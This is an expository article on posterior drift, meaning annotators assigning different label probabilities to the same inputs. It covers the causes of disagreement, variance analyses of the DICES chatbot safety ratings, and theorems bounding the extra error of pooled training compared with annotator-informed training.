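# Posterior drift in supervised learning: when annotators label the same input differently and pooled training suffers

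## What posterior drift is and how annotators produce it

Posterior drift occurs when the probability of each label for the same input differs between data sources. These sources are often annotators, the people who label inputs such as sentences or images. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a dataset on sentiment about old age. Five annotators rated the sentiment of the sentence "Old people's appearance contains so much lived life." Two chose "very positive", two chose "somewhat positive" and one chose "very negative".

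It's possible that none of the five annotators made a mistake. The fifth may have taken the sentence as a remark about wrinkles while the others took it as a compliment, and may well give the same answer next week. A model trained on all five labels without annotator identities can return only one answer for the sentence, which will be wrong for at least one annotator.

### Learning from labels

In supervised learning, a program learns to predict a label Y from an input X by fitting examples that people have labelled. P(X) is how often each input occurs in the data. P(Y|X) is the probability of each label given the input, and statisticians call it the posterior because it applies after one has seen the input. (Bayesian statistics also uses "posterior" for beliefs about a model's parameters.) For the sentence about old people, the five labels give a rough estimate of P(Y|X): 0.4 for "very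 positive", 0.4 for "somewhat positive" and 0.2 for "very negative".

A loss function puts a price on each wrong prediction. The simplest one charges 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Ideally a model would have the lowest average loss over all the data it will ever meet, but nobody has those data, so training looks for the model with the lowest average loss on the labels in hand. This is empirical risk minimisation. Zhu and colleagues apply it to N annotators by first averaging the loss of a model f over each person's labels. For annotator i, who has labelled $n_i$ inputs, that average is

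$$L_i(f) = \frac{\ell(f(x_{i1}),\, y_{i1}) + \dots + \ell(f(x_{i n_i}),\, y_{i n_i})}{n_i}$$

where ℓ is the loss, $x_{ij}$ is the j-th input that annotator i labelled and $y_{ij}$ is the label. Training then picks the model for which the mean of these averages is lowest:

$$f_{\text{pool}} = \arg\min_f \frac{L_1(f) + \dots + L_N(f)}{N}$$

Each annotator's average has the same weight, so someone who labelled ten sentences counts as much as someone who labelled a thousand. In pooled training, the model $f$ receives only the input. Annotator-informed training replaces $f(x_{ij})$ with $f(x_{ij}, m_i)$, where $m_i$ is information about the annotator, such as an identifier, an age or a set of past labels.

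### Posterior drift and the shifts it resembles

Two data sources can differ in several ways that are easy to confuse. The table below illustrates them with invented figures for harsh and mild comments, each labeled "offensive" or "not offensive".

| Source of data | Share of harsh comments | Chance of "offensive" if harsh | Chance of "offensive" if mild | Overall share of "offensive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
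| Reference | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Covariate shift | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| Change in label frequency | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Posterior drift | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, but each input still gets the same label. For example, an annotator who moves to a forum with more harsh comments labels more of them "offensive" while applying the same standard as before.

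A change in label frequency (also "label shift", "target shift" or "prior probability shift") means that one class becomes more common while the members of each class look the same as before. The usual example is an epidemic, in which more people are ill but the symptoms of the illness are unchanged, so someone with a cough is more likely to have the disease. P(Y|X) therefore changes here too, although the criteria for being ill do not. Scott (2018) shows this with Bayes' rule in *A Generalized Neyman-Pearson Criterion for Optimal Domain Adaptation*. The odds of the label rise by the same factor for every input. In the table they rise fourfold, from 4 to 16 for harsh comments and from 1/4 to 1 for mild ones.

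Posterior drift in the strict sense therefore requires both a change in P(Y|X) and an unchanged distribution of inputs, as in the last row, where the comments are the same and the verdicts differ. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) define this situation as "concept shift" in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* and remark that the area's terminology is still confusing.

A simple way to keep P(X) equal across annotators is to give them all the same items. Any gap in their label rates beyond sampling error must then come from P(Y|X). When annotators label different items, the gap can come from P(X), P(Y|X), or both. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) describes an annotator with so few labels that it was hard to tell an unusual labeling habit from an unusual selection of items.

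Concept drift is the older name for a change over time in how the same input is labeled. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of a patchy pattern on a chest X-ray that used to be labeled "bacterial pneumonia" but after 2020 might be labeled "COVID-19 pneumonia". The last row of the table could describe such a case if the two people were replaced by two periods. In practice the two cases differ considerably, because newer labels replace older ones, whereas the labels of two annotators who disagree today are both current.

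### Where disagreement comes from

Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, survey more than 110 papers on annotator disagreement in language tasks and sort its causes into data, task and annotator factors. Data factors are properties of the item, such as missing context, very short text, ambiguous wording and questions that the text cannot settle. Task factors come from the question and the working conditions, and include vague guidelines, the interface, the order of the items and fatigue. They also include the rating scale, since fine-grained scales produce more disagreement than yes-or-no labels. Annotator factors cover individual traits such as personality and moral values, group attributes such as age, gender and political orientation, and inconsistency. The survey cites Gavin Abercrombie and colleagues, who found that annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across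 four language tasks.

Variation from these causes can also be classified as systematic or random. Only systematic variation recurs, so a model can learn it. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023), an earlier scheme for online toxicity, put "true" randomness in a separate category, alongside differences between raters, problems in the text and unclear instructions. The later scheme suits a learning problem better because it separates learnable variation from random variation for every cause.

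Posterior drift between annotators comes from variation that is systematic and tied to the person. If a sentence leaves every annotator equally torn, P(Y|X) is flat but identical across annotators, so there is no drift. Ambiguity produces drift when one annotator habitually resolves it one way and another habitually resolves it the other way. The same is true of vague guidelines. Xu and Jurgens note such interactions and concede that the three kinds of factor sometimes cannot be separated cleanly. They also warn that disagreement in a dataset may mix real differences of perspective with confusion and tiredness.

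### Thresholds, readings, values and slips

The simplest way for two people to differ is in where they draw the line. Suppose that annotators perceive the severity s(x) of a comment alike, apart from momentary noise, and that annotator a says "offensive" once the perceived severity passes a personal threshold $t_a$. With the usual logistic form for the noise,

$$P(\text{offensive} \mid x, a) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s(x)-t_a)}}$$

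An annotator with threshold 4 labels a comment of severity 5 "offensive" with probability 0.73, while an annotator with threshold 6 does so with probability 0.27. For a comment of severity 9, the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.95. The drift is large for borderline comments and almost zero for extreme ones, and both annotators still rank the comments in the same order.

Real ratings show a similar pattern. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts scored aesthetic quality from 1 to 5 and used the scale very differently. Their mean scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of 1s and 5s ranged from 10% for one expert to 81% for another. Yet they broadly agreed on the order, since each expert's ranking correlated with the consensus ranking at between 0.71 and 0.87.

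Other evidence for differing thresholds is weaker than it looks. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines HateXplain, a dataset of social media posts, where annotators disagreed on 48.7% of 15,383 training posts. Among the 950 test posts with disagreement, 42.6% were split only between "hate speech" and "offensive". This concentration at one boundary is consistent with differing thresholds, as the paper says, but annotators who shared one threshold and applied it slightly inconsistently would also disagree most at the boundary.

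A single threshold may also be too crude. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* finds that annotators differ in how readily they apply several emotion labels at once and also in which neighbouring emotions they merge.

Annotators who interpret the same instructions differently can disagree about which of two posts is more toxic, as well as about how toxic a post must be to get the label. Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, gave annotators a standard definition of toxicity: a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" comment that is likely to make people leave the discussion. One annotator may focus on whether a comment is rude and another on whether it would make people leave. The first would then label foul-mouthed banter between friends toxic and a courteous post about the inferiority of some group non-toxic, while the second would do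 the opposite. Because they rank the two posts in reverse order, different thresholds on a shared scale can't explain their disagreement.

People also read the item itself differently. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) reports a case from natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Three annotators chose "neutral" because the first sentence did not mention the point at issue. The fourth drew on background knowledge and chose "contradiction".

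Two annotators may agree on what a comment means and what the instructions ask, yet disagree about whether the comment is acceptable. For example, one may find a call for violence against a notorious criminal hateful, while the other thinks it is deserved. Sang and Stanton (2021), in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, found that people's ratings of hate speech differed systematically with age and personality. They suggest that older respondents hold different beliefs about content that advocates violence or makes groundless accusations. They acknowledge that their statistics are stronger evidence for the pattern of responses than for the beliefs behind it.

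A random slip behaves differently from all of these. Suppose that an annotator has a settled view but, with probability ε, loses attention and picks one of K labels at random. The posterior becomes

$$P'(y \mid x) = (1-\varepsilon)\,P(y \mid x) + \frac{\varepsilon}{K}$$

Suppose there are five labels, with a probability of 0.9 on "very negative" and 0.025 on each of the others. With ε = 0.25, "very negative" falls to 0.725 and the others rise to about 0.069. The distribution is flatter, but the most likely label stays the same, as it does for any ε below 1. A tired annotator who always clicks the first option can change the most likely label, but a model can learn that habit.

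One label per person cannot separate slips from settled views. Imagine a comment that half of all annotators call offensive 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, and a second comment on which every annotator tosses a coin. In both cases two annotators drawn at random disagree half the time. The difference appears only when the same person answers twice: self-contradiction occurs in 18% of pairs for the first comment and 50% for the second. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) turns this into an identity for two-way choices, with the answers coded as +1 and −1:

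$$D_{\text{diff}} - D_{\text{same}} = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

$D_{\text{diff}}$ is the rate at which different annotators disagree with each other, and $D_{\text{same}}$ is the rate at which one annotator disagrees with themselves. τ is the persistent part of the disagreement, the variance between annotators in their average answer. It is 0.64 for the first comment and 0 for the second.

Few datasets contain such repeats, so most evidence is indirect. In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), annotators could choose several labels for an item but chose only one in 83% of responses. The paper concludes that much of the variation lies between individuals and not in each individual's own uncertainty. But an annotator who chooses a single label doesn't always choose it again, and the 25% inconsistency that Abercrombie and colleagues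 found suggests that slips account for a fair part of the remaining variation.

### Where the term comes from

Scott introduced the term "posterior drift" in work on domain adaptation, the problem of training on one source of data and predicting on another. In Scott's definition, both sources have the same P(X), and the posterior in one is a strictly increasing function of the posterior in the other, so both rank the inputs in the same order. One application was annotator noise, where one source is a true labeller and the other is a fallible human. In *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Classification*, Cai and Wei (2019) dropped the increasing function from their general model but assumed that both sources agree on the most likely label for every input. Their first example is crowdsourcing, where a project has many cheap labels from the public and a few better ones from experts.

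Zhu and colleagues applied the term to almost the opposite case. Their formal definition requires the most likely label to change with the information about the annotator on more than a negligible share of inputs. Annotators who differ only in how often they make mistakes fit Cai and Wei's assumption but fall outside this definition. The two thresholds in the example above satisfy Scott's condition but violate Cai and Wei's, since the most likely label flips at severity 5. The two readings of "toxic" violate both Scott's condition and Cai and Wei's. All of these cases count as posterior drift in the broad sense of any difference in P(Y|X) between sources.

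Other fields have described posterior drift independently, under other names. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), on training across many users' devices, lists "same features, different label" as a kind of concept shift and attributes it to personal preferences. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) calls it "annotation shift" and describes it in hospitals with different grading policies or less experienced graders.

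Researchers who study annotators also adopted two other terms. Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, proposed "data perspectivism". Its weak form collects many labels per item and reduces them to one, usually by a vote, while its strong form keeps them all through training and evaluation. They meant it for medicine as well as for matters of taste, and cite a study of ovarian cancer slides in which agreement between graders reached only 0.25 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, preferred "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all be right. Plank also distinguished variation from errors, such as lapses of attention.

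The difference in vocabulary accompanies a disagreement about whether one group's labels should count as the truth. In Cai and Wei's crowdsourcing example, the experts' labels are the target, and the public's labels are useful to the extent that they help predict the experts'. Strong perspectivism has no such target, and each annotator's posterior is something to predict in its own right.

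## Chatbot safety ratings: measuring drift when everyone rates the same conversations

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes DICES-350, in which every annotator judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. Differences in their label rates therefore cannot come from differences in P(X). In most datasets, by contrast, each item goes to only three to five annotators, and different annotators see different items.

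### The design of DICES-350

The conversations come from a collection of 8,000 in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe or undesirable answer. Each has at most five turns, and the annotators judged the chatbot's last reply. Half of the sampled conversations had already been labeled "unsafe", so unsafe content is much more common in the sample than in everyday use.

The researchers wanted 120 annotators in the United States, split equally among twelve groups (three age bands crossed with four racial or ethnic groups). They recruited 123 and dropped 19 for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The remaining 104 were less balanced than planned. Of these, 49 belonged to the youngest band, Gen Z, and 13 described themselves as multiracial, which was not one of the four planned racial or ethnic groups.

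Aroyo and colleagues report 36,400 ratings, from 104 annotators who each rated 350 conversations. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained language models on these ratings with demographic inputs. They also count 104 annotators but report only 36,050 ratings. The difference is 350, one annotator's share, so their copy of the data probably covers 103 people.

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) also mentions unusually frequent disagreement with other annotators as a ground for suspicion. The suspects' answers were checked by hand before anyone was excluded. Still, a careful annotator with an unusual standard would also attract suspicion this way, so the filtered data may understate the drift.

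Annotators answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to 16 safety questions about each conversation, covering harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and breaches of policy such as promoting a brand. The overall rating was "unsafe" if any answer was "yes", "unsure" if there was no "yes" but at least one "unsure", and "safe" otherwise. Just over 60% of the ratings were safe, 33% were unsafe and 6% were unsure.

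The rule magnifies small differences between annotators, and a single "yes" marks a conversation unsafe even if it was a careless click. If one annotator answers "yes" to each of the 16 questions 2% of the time and another does so 4% of the time, independently across questions, the first would rate 28% of conversations unsafe and the second 48%.

Safety experts at Google also labelled all 350 conversations and disagreed with the annotators' majority vote on 34% of them. The experts chose "unsafe" and the majority "safe" for 30% of the conversations, while the reverse happened for 4%. A stricter threshold among the experts could explain this imbalance, but the experts also define the guidelines and may recognise breaches that other people miss.

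### Differences between groups

Agreement among the annotators was low. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports an alpha of 0.24, a measure that works like kappa, and found that demographic traits predicted the ratings only weakly. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) also reports a figure of 0.24 for a later dataset of 1,000 AI-generated images and their prompts.

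Which group has the most internal agreement depends on the measure. Latine annotators had the highest agreement after correction for chance, while White annotators had the largest majorities for the most popular answer. Both can be true because a group that calls nearly everything safe has large majorities but may agree little beyond chance.

Homan and colleagues illustrate the differences with a conversation in which a person proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to be there when they return. Of the 104 annotators, 61 rated it unsafe, 35 safe and 8 unsure. Among Black annotators, 70% rated it unsafe, compared with 36% of White annotators. The researchers suggest that the history of racial violence against Black Americans explains the gap.

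These percentages come from 23 Black and 25 White annotators, so the 34-point gap has a standard error of about 14 points. Because this conversation was chosen after the ratings were collected, and some of 350 conversations would show large gaps by chance, the gap is weaker evidence than it would be if someone had picked the conversation in advance, when it would be fairly strong. A model fitted to all the ratings gives a better estimate of how much the groups differ.

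### Splitting the variance

Such a model has to separate differences between conversations from differences between people. A multilevel model does this by giving each conversation and each annotator its own adjustment to the average rating. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, write the basic version as

$$H_{ij} = \beta_0 + u_i + v_j + \epsilon_{ij}$$

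where $H_{ij}$ is annotator i's rating of item j and $\beta_0$ is the overall average. The term $u_i$ is the annotator's general leaning towards high or low ratings, $v_j$ is how high the item scores with everyone, and $\epsilon_{ij}$ is the residual, or whatever remains. The leanings, item scores and residuals each have a variance, which the model estimates. Demographic groups enter as further terms, so that $u_i$ becomes an annotator's distance from what their group membership predicts.

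In an invented example, annotators A1 and A2 belong to one group and B1 and B2 to another. All four rate how dangerous the same two conversations are on a scale from 0 to 10.

| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation 1 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| Conversation 2 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Mean | 3 | 7 | 5 | 9 | 6 |

The conversation means, 8 and 4, are each 2 away from the overall mean of 6, so the variance between conversations is 2² = 4. The group means, 5 and 7, are each 1 away from 6, so the variance between groups is 1. Every annotator's mean is 2 away from their group's mean, so the variance between annotators within groups is 4.

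The residual is the difference between the actual rating and the sum of its parts. For A1's rating of conversation 1, the parts add up to 6 + 2 − 1 − 2 = 5, but A1 gave it a 6. Each of the eight ratings differs from its sum by 1, so the residual variance is 1. The four variances add up to 10, the total variance of the eight ratings. Conversations account for 40% of it, groups for 10%, individuals for 40% and the residual for 10%.

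With real data, simple averages would exaggerate the differences between annotators, because an annotator with few ratings can have a high average by luck. A multilevel model accounts for this when it estimates the variances, and it pulls uncertain individual estimates towards the overall average.

An annotator's adjustment $u_i$ works like the personal threshold described earlier, since it moves all of that person's ratings up or down together. Someone who is strict about slurs and relaxed about medical advice may have an adjustment of zero. These differences in strictness between topics then go into the residual, along with the person's mistakes.

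Homan and colleagues fitted models of this kind to DICES-350 and its larger companion DICES-990, which has annotators in India and the United States. Together the two datasets have 252 annotators and 1,340 conversations. The models treat "safe", "unsure" and "unsafe" as steps on a hidden scale of perceived danger, measured in units of the residual's standard deviation. The paper reports its estimates in exponentiated form, so recovering the variances requires taking logarithms. In the model without demographics, the variances are about 0.79 for conversations, 0.71 for annotators and 1 for the residual, or roughly 32%, 28% and 40% of the total.

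When demographics are added to the model as separate terms, South Asian annotators are 1.12 units above White annotators and East Asian annotators are 0.64 units below them. The South Asian figure may partly reflect country, because DICES-990 has many annotators in India and the model has no term for where people live. Younger annotators also gave more "unsafe" ratings than older ones, except on the lynching conversation, where older annotators gave more.

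A further model lets the effect of race vary with gender, age, education and the phase of data collection. In the first phase, the difference between East Asian women and White men is the sum of the terms for East Asian annotators (−0.14), women (0.24) and the combination of the two (−0.77), which gives −0.66. Without the combination term, the estimate for East Asian women would be slightly above that for White men. The same sum for South Asian women gives 0.93, but their combination term is less certain, with a 95% interval that includes zero. For scale, annotators with the same demographic profile still differ from each other with a standard deviation of about 0.8.

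Clear differences for South Asian and East Asian annotators already appear in the simpler model, so the paper's estimates don't support its conclusion that race matters only in combination with other characteristics. In the model with combinations, the term for race alone compares men of each other race with White men in the first phase, so a small value doesn't mean that the average difference is small. The paper also acknowledges that the combinations add very little predictive accuracy.

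The overall share of variance that demographics explain is less clear. Homan and colleagues attribute about 28% of the variance to demographics and collection phase. Including these terms in the model should then greatly reduce the variance between annotators, but it is 0.81 with them and 0.71 without. One possible reason is that 44 annotators did not report their race, so the two models may not cover the same people.

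Some of the most striking results come from very few annotators. The ten Indigenous annotators' chance of choosing "unsafe" rose from 20% for conversations that experts considered benign to 53% for extreme ones, while White annotators' chance rose by only 11 percentage points.

### What explains the differences between individuals

Saakyan and colleagues measured how much the variance between annotators falls when a model includes their demographics. Across eight safety datasets, including DICES-990, it fell by an average of 5.25%. Cultural zone, which groups countries by responses to the World Values Survey, gave a reduction of 5.08%. If annotators account for 28% of all variance, as in Homan and colleagues' basic model, a 5.25% reduction in their share is about 1.5% of the total.

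A small average difference can hide large differences on particular items. Saakyan and colleagues estimate that annotation that ignores culture would label roughly 10% of items safe even though people from some cultural background consider them unsafe.

*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) has the most ratings of the eight datasets. Its 4,309 participants, from 21 countries in eight regions, each rated the offensiveness of 40 English-language comments on a five-point scale. Every comment received ratings from at least three people in each region. Participants also filled in a questionnaire on six moral concerns, such as care for others, loyalty and purity.

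*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, the companion paper by Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023), attributes 39.5% of the variance in these ratings to individual differences, 2.9% to country and 0.7% to region. Regional averages still range from 0.80 in Oceania and the Sinosphere (China and neighbouring countries) to 1.19 in the Arab countries. The regional differences were smaller, but did not disappear, among the half of participants who received a definition of extremely offensive language.

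This research only partly supports the claim Xu and Jurgens cite it for, that moral values influence judgments of offensiveness more than geography does. The 39.5% covers everything stable about a person, including their moral values and how they use a rating scale. Someone who scored one point above their country's average on care rated comments just 0.14 points more offensive, and for purity the difference was 0.05 points.

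Sorting people by moral profile also produced less coherent groups than sorting them by region. Davani and colleagues divided agreement within each group by agreement between that group and everyone else. The ratio was significantly above 1 for six of the eight regions but only one of six clusters of people with similar moral scores. People in a region may agree with each other slightly more than with outsiders while still differing widely among themselves.

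Beliefs about the subject of a text may matter more than general values. Maarten Sap and colleagues (2022) collected toxicity ratings from 641 people on 15 posts, and from another 173 people on about 600 posts. Some posts were anti-Black, some were vulgar and some used African American English. According to Homan and colleagues, annotators' characteristics were related to how often they flagged the anti-Black posts, but less strongly to their ratings of the other two kinds. Xu and Jurgens cite the same study as linking racial or political attitudes to toxicity ratings, including ratings of African American English.

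*Who and What?* (2026) reports that only two annotator characteristics predicted toxicity ratings consistently across all three splits of its data: how comfortable the annotator was with seeing the particular post, and how strongly they wanted it removed. Both are almost the same judgment as the toxicity rating itself, so they explain little about why people differ, and nobody could use them to predict a rating without first asking the annotator about the post.

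Group differences may be absent in other tasks. Biester and colleagues (2022) found no consistent demographic effects in ratings of word similarity, sentiment and whether one sentence follows from another. Orlikowski and colleagues suggest that group effects are strongest where the content concerns the annotator's own group, such as homophobic comments rated by LGBTQ people. The lynching conversation fits this pattern, but most word pairs can't show it because they don't concern any annotator's group.

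### Telling preference from error

Only repeated answers from the same person can show how much of the residual is error, and DICES-350 has none. For *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found 56 that reported how often annotators agreed with themselves.

They then ran their own test with four tasks of 50 items each. Sixteen crowdworkers labeled all the items and labeled them again two weeks later.

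| Task | Agreement between annotators | Agreement with own earlier answer |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 68.3% | 74.4% |
| Sentiment | 63.6% | 69.2% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 58.6% | 72.6% |
| Whether a word refers to something | 76.2% | 80.5% |
| All four | 66.7% | 74.2% |

The annotators' individual rates of self-agreement all fell between 67.5% and 81.5%, so the instability did not come from a few careless people. An earlier hate-speech study by the same group found self-agreement of 74.5%.

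Annotators labeling offensive language disagreed with each other on 31.7% of items and with their own earlier labels on 25.6%. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* gives an identity by which the difference, 6.1 points, is the persistent part, so only about a fifth of the disagreement between annotators was stable enough to count as posterior drift. The share could be quite different in other datasets, because Abercrombie and colleagues chose items on which earlier annotators had disagreed.

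They also hoped to classify individual items. An item should be subjective if people disagree with each other but not with themselves, and ambiguous or difficult if they disagree with both. To check this, two researchers read the items and labelled each one subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. The two often disagreed (kappa ranged from 0.02 to 0.47 across tasks), and their final labels had no significant relation to the agreement rates, so reading a text is evidently a poor way to tell whether a disagreement about it comes from preference or error.

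Inconsistency also limits how well any model can predict a person. Suppose that an annotator gives their more frequent answer to a yes-or-no item with probability a. The best possible model predicts that answer and is right with probability a. Two independent answers from the annotator match with probability

$$a^2 + (1-a)^2$$

For offensive language, an annotator's repeated labels for the same item matched 74.4% of the time on average. If a, the probability that the annotator gives their more likely label, is the same for every item, it must be 0.85, and the best model would be right 85% of the time. If the annotator is instead certain about some items and chooses at random for the rest, 51% of items must be labelled at random, since random labels match half the time. The best model would then be right 74.4% of the time. Any other mixture would put the best model's accuracy between these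 two figures.

On these disputed items, even a model with complete knowledge of an annotator would wrongly predict between 15% and 26% of their answers. The calculation assumes that annotators answered independently the second time and had not changed their minds. The true minimum error is higher if some remembered their first answers, and lower if some had changed their minds.

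## What pooled training learns and what it loses

An annotator's own inconsistency limits the accuracy of even a model that receives the annotator's identity as input. A pooled model doesn't receive this information, so it makes additional errors when annotators have different most likely labels for the same input. Zhu and colleagues derive lower and upper bounds on this additional error.

An invented example illustrates their results. Two groups of annotators label the same text. Group A supplies 60% of the labels and calls the text "offensive" with probability 0.9. Group B supplies the other 40% and calls it "offensive" with probability 0.2. With only one text, the formulas need no averaging over texts.

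### The average posterior

A pooled model never sees which group a label came from. The probability of a label, as far as the model can tell, is an average over the groups:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_m P(m \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, m)$$

Here m is the group and P(m|x) is that group's share of the labels for text x. The average probability of "offensive" is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62.

A model that must output a single label makes the fewest errors by choosing the most likely one, which is "offensive". It then gets wrong 10% of group A's labels, 80% of group B's, and 38% overall.

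Many models output a probability q of "offensive" instead, and train on log-loss. This charges −log₂ q if the label turns out to be "offensive" and −log₂(1 − q) if it doesn't. The average charge in the example is

$$-0.62\log_2 q - 0.38\log_2(1-q)$$

The derivative is zero where 0.62/q = 0.38/(1 − q), so the best q is 0.62. The best pooled model therefore outputs the average posterior, even though 0.62 is far from either group's true posterior.

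In pooled training, the model is trained on conflicting labels one at a time. *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) proves that training on one randomly drawn vote per item has the same expected loss as training on the vote shares. It also compares the two on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs with many human labels each, where accuracy was 87.0% with drawn votes and 86.9% with vote shares. Shuffling the vote shares between photographs reduced accuracy to 12%, close to chance for ten classes. Contradictory labels for the same input therefore don't prevent a model from learning their average, as long as they stay attached to the right input.

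The average depends on who did the labelling. If group A's share fell below 3/7, or about 43%, the average would drop below 0.5 and the pooled model would classify the same text as "not offensive", even though no annotator had changed their mind.

The pooled-training formula gives each annotator equal weight, but a version that counts every label equally moves the average towards the annotators who labelled the most.

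### Three Bayes risks

The Bayes risk is the lowest error rate that any classifier can reach with the information it receives. Zhu and colleagues define one for each of three amounts of information. With D for the annotator and M for whatever the model learns about the annotator, they are

$$R_{\text{pool}} = \mathbb{E}\left[1-\max_y P(y \mid X)\right]$$

$$R_{\text{DI}} = \mathbb{E}\left[1-\max_y P(y \mid X, M)\right]$$

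$$R_{\text{full}} = \mathbb{E}\left[1-\max_y P(y \mid X, D)\right]$$

The symbol 𝔼 means the average over texts and annotators. R_pool is the best possible result of pooled training, which Zhu and colleagues call pooling empirical risk minimisation (pooling-ERM). R_DI is the best possible result of annotator-informed training, which they call domain-informed ERM (DI-ERM). R_full is the result of a classifier given every annotator's exact posterior.

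In the example, M is the group. An informed classifier answers "offensive" for group A and "not offensive" for group B, so it errs on 10% of A's labels and 20% of B's. Its overall error is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.14.

Individuals within a group may still differ in ways the group average doesn't show. Suppose that everyone in group A is alike, but a quarter of group B calls the text "offensive" with probability 0.8 and the rest of B never does. B's average is still 0.2. A classifier that receives the annotator's identity as input can predict "offensive" for that quarter with an error rate of only 20%, and make no errors on the rest of B.

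| Information available to the classifier | Bayes risk | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Text | R_pool | 0.38 |
| Text and group | R_DI | 0.14 |
| Text and individual annotator | R_full | 0.08 |

The three risks always come in this order:

$$R_{\text{pool}} \geq R_{\text{DI}} \geq R_{\text{full}}$$

The first inequality holds because a classifier that receives M can ignore it and behave exactly like the best pooled classifier, so the best informed classifier can't be worse. Similarly, a classifier that receives X, M and D can ignore D, so the best of these can't be worse than the best one with X and M. Zhu and colleagues assume that M adds nothing once D is known. For example, an annotator's age doesn't help a classifier that already has that annotator's exact posterior. The best classifier with X and D is therefore as good as the best one with all three, which gives the second inequality.

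This ordering allows all three risks to be equal. It takes a further argument to show when M actually reduces the error.

### Theorem 1: the cost of each wrong answer

The harm from pooled training depends on the margin γ(x, m), the gap between the probabilities of the most likely and second most likely labels for text x and annotator information m. Group A's margin is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and group B's is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

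Let f_pool(x) be the label chosen by the best pooled classifier and f_DI(x, m) the label chosen by the best informed one. Let w(x, m) be 1 if these two labels differ and 0 if they are the same. Theorem 1 states that

$$\mathbb{E}\left[w(X,M)\,\gamma(X,M)\right] \;\leq\; R_{\text{pool}}-R_{\text{DI}} \;\leq\; \mathbb{E}\left[w(X,M)\right]$$

The upper bound is how often the classifiers disagree. The lower bound counts each disagreement in proportion to its margin.

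The proof takes one text x and one value m at a time:

1. The informed classifier is right with probability P(f_DI | x, m) and the pooled one with probability P(f_pool | x, m). The difference between them is the pooled classifier's loss for this x and m.
2. If both choose the same label, the difference is zero.
3. If they choose different labels, the informed classifier has the most likely label for m. The pooled classifier has at best the second most likely, so the difference is at least the margin.
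4. No difference between two probabilities can exceed 1.
5. Averaging over all texts and all values of M gives both bounds.

In the example, the classifiers agree for group A and disagree for group B. Group B has 40% of the labels and a margin of 0.6, so the lower bound is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 and the upper bound is 0.4. The actual gap is 0.38 − 0.14 = 0.24, which equals the lower bound.

With two labels, the lower bound always equals the gap, because a pooled classifier that misses the most likely label must have chosen the other one. With more labels, the gap can exceed the bound. If a group's probabilities for three labels are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the pooled classifier picks the third, it loses 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 on that group, while the margin is only 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3.

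The same proof works for the gap between R_DI and R_full, with individual annotators in place of groups. In the example, the group-informed classifier gives the wrong answer for a quarter of group B, or 10% of all labels, and the margin on those labels is 0.6. The gap is therefore 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, which matches the table.

Now suppose that group B calls the text "offensive" with probability 0.6. The average posterior rises to 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.78. Both classifiers answer "offensive" for everyone, so both have an error of 0.22. The groups still differ by 30 percentage points, but knowing the group no longer prevents any errors. In general, the gap in error is zero whenever the two classifiers always agree. If the gap is zero and they sometimes disagree, the labels they disagree over must be tied.

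### Theorem 2: a guaranteed gain

Theorem 1 needs the pooled classifier's answer to every text. Theorem 2 gives a cruder guarantee that needs only two numbers. The first, γ, is a margin that every text and every value of M must reach. The second, ε, is how often the informed classifier gives different answers to the same text for two independently drawn values of M. For any distribution that satisfies both conditions,

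$$R_{\text{pool}}-R_{\text{DI}} \geq \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon}{2}$$

To see why, fix a text and draw two annotators at random. If the informed classifier gives them different labels, at least one of those labels must differ from the pooled classifier's. The chance of this is at most twice the chance that one random annotator's label differs from it. Hence

$$P(\text{two annotators get different labels}) \leq 2\,P(\text{one annotator's label differs from the pooled label})$$

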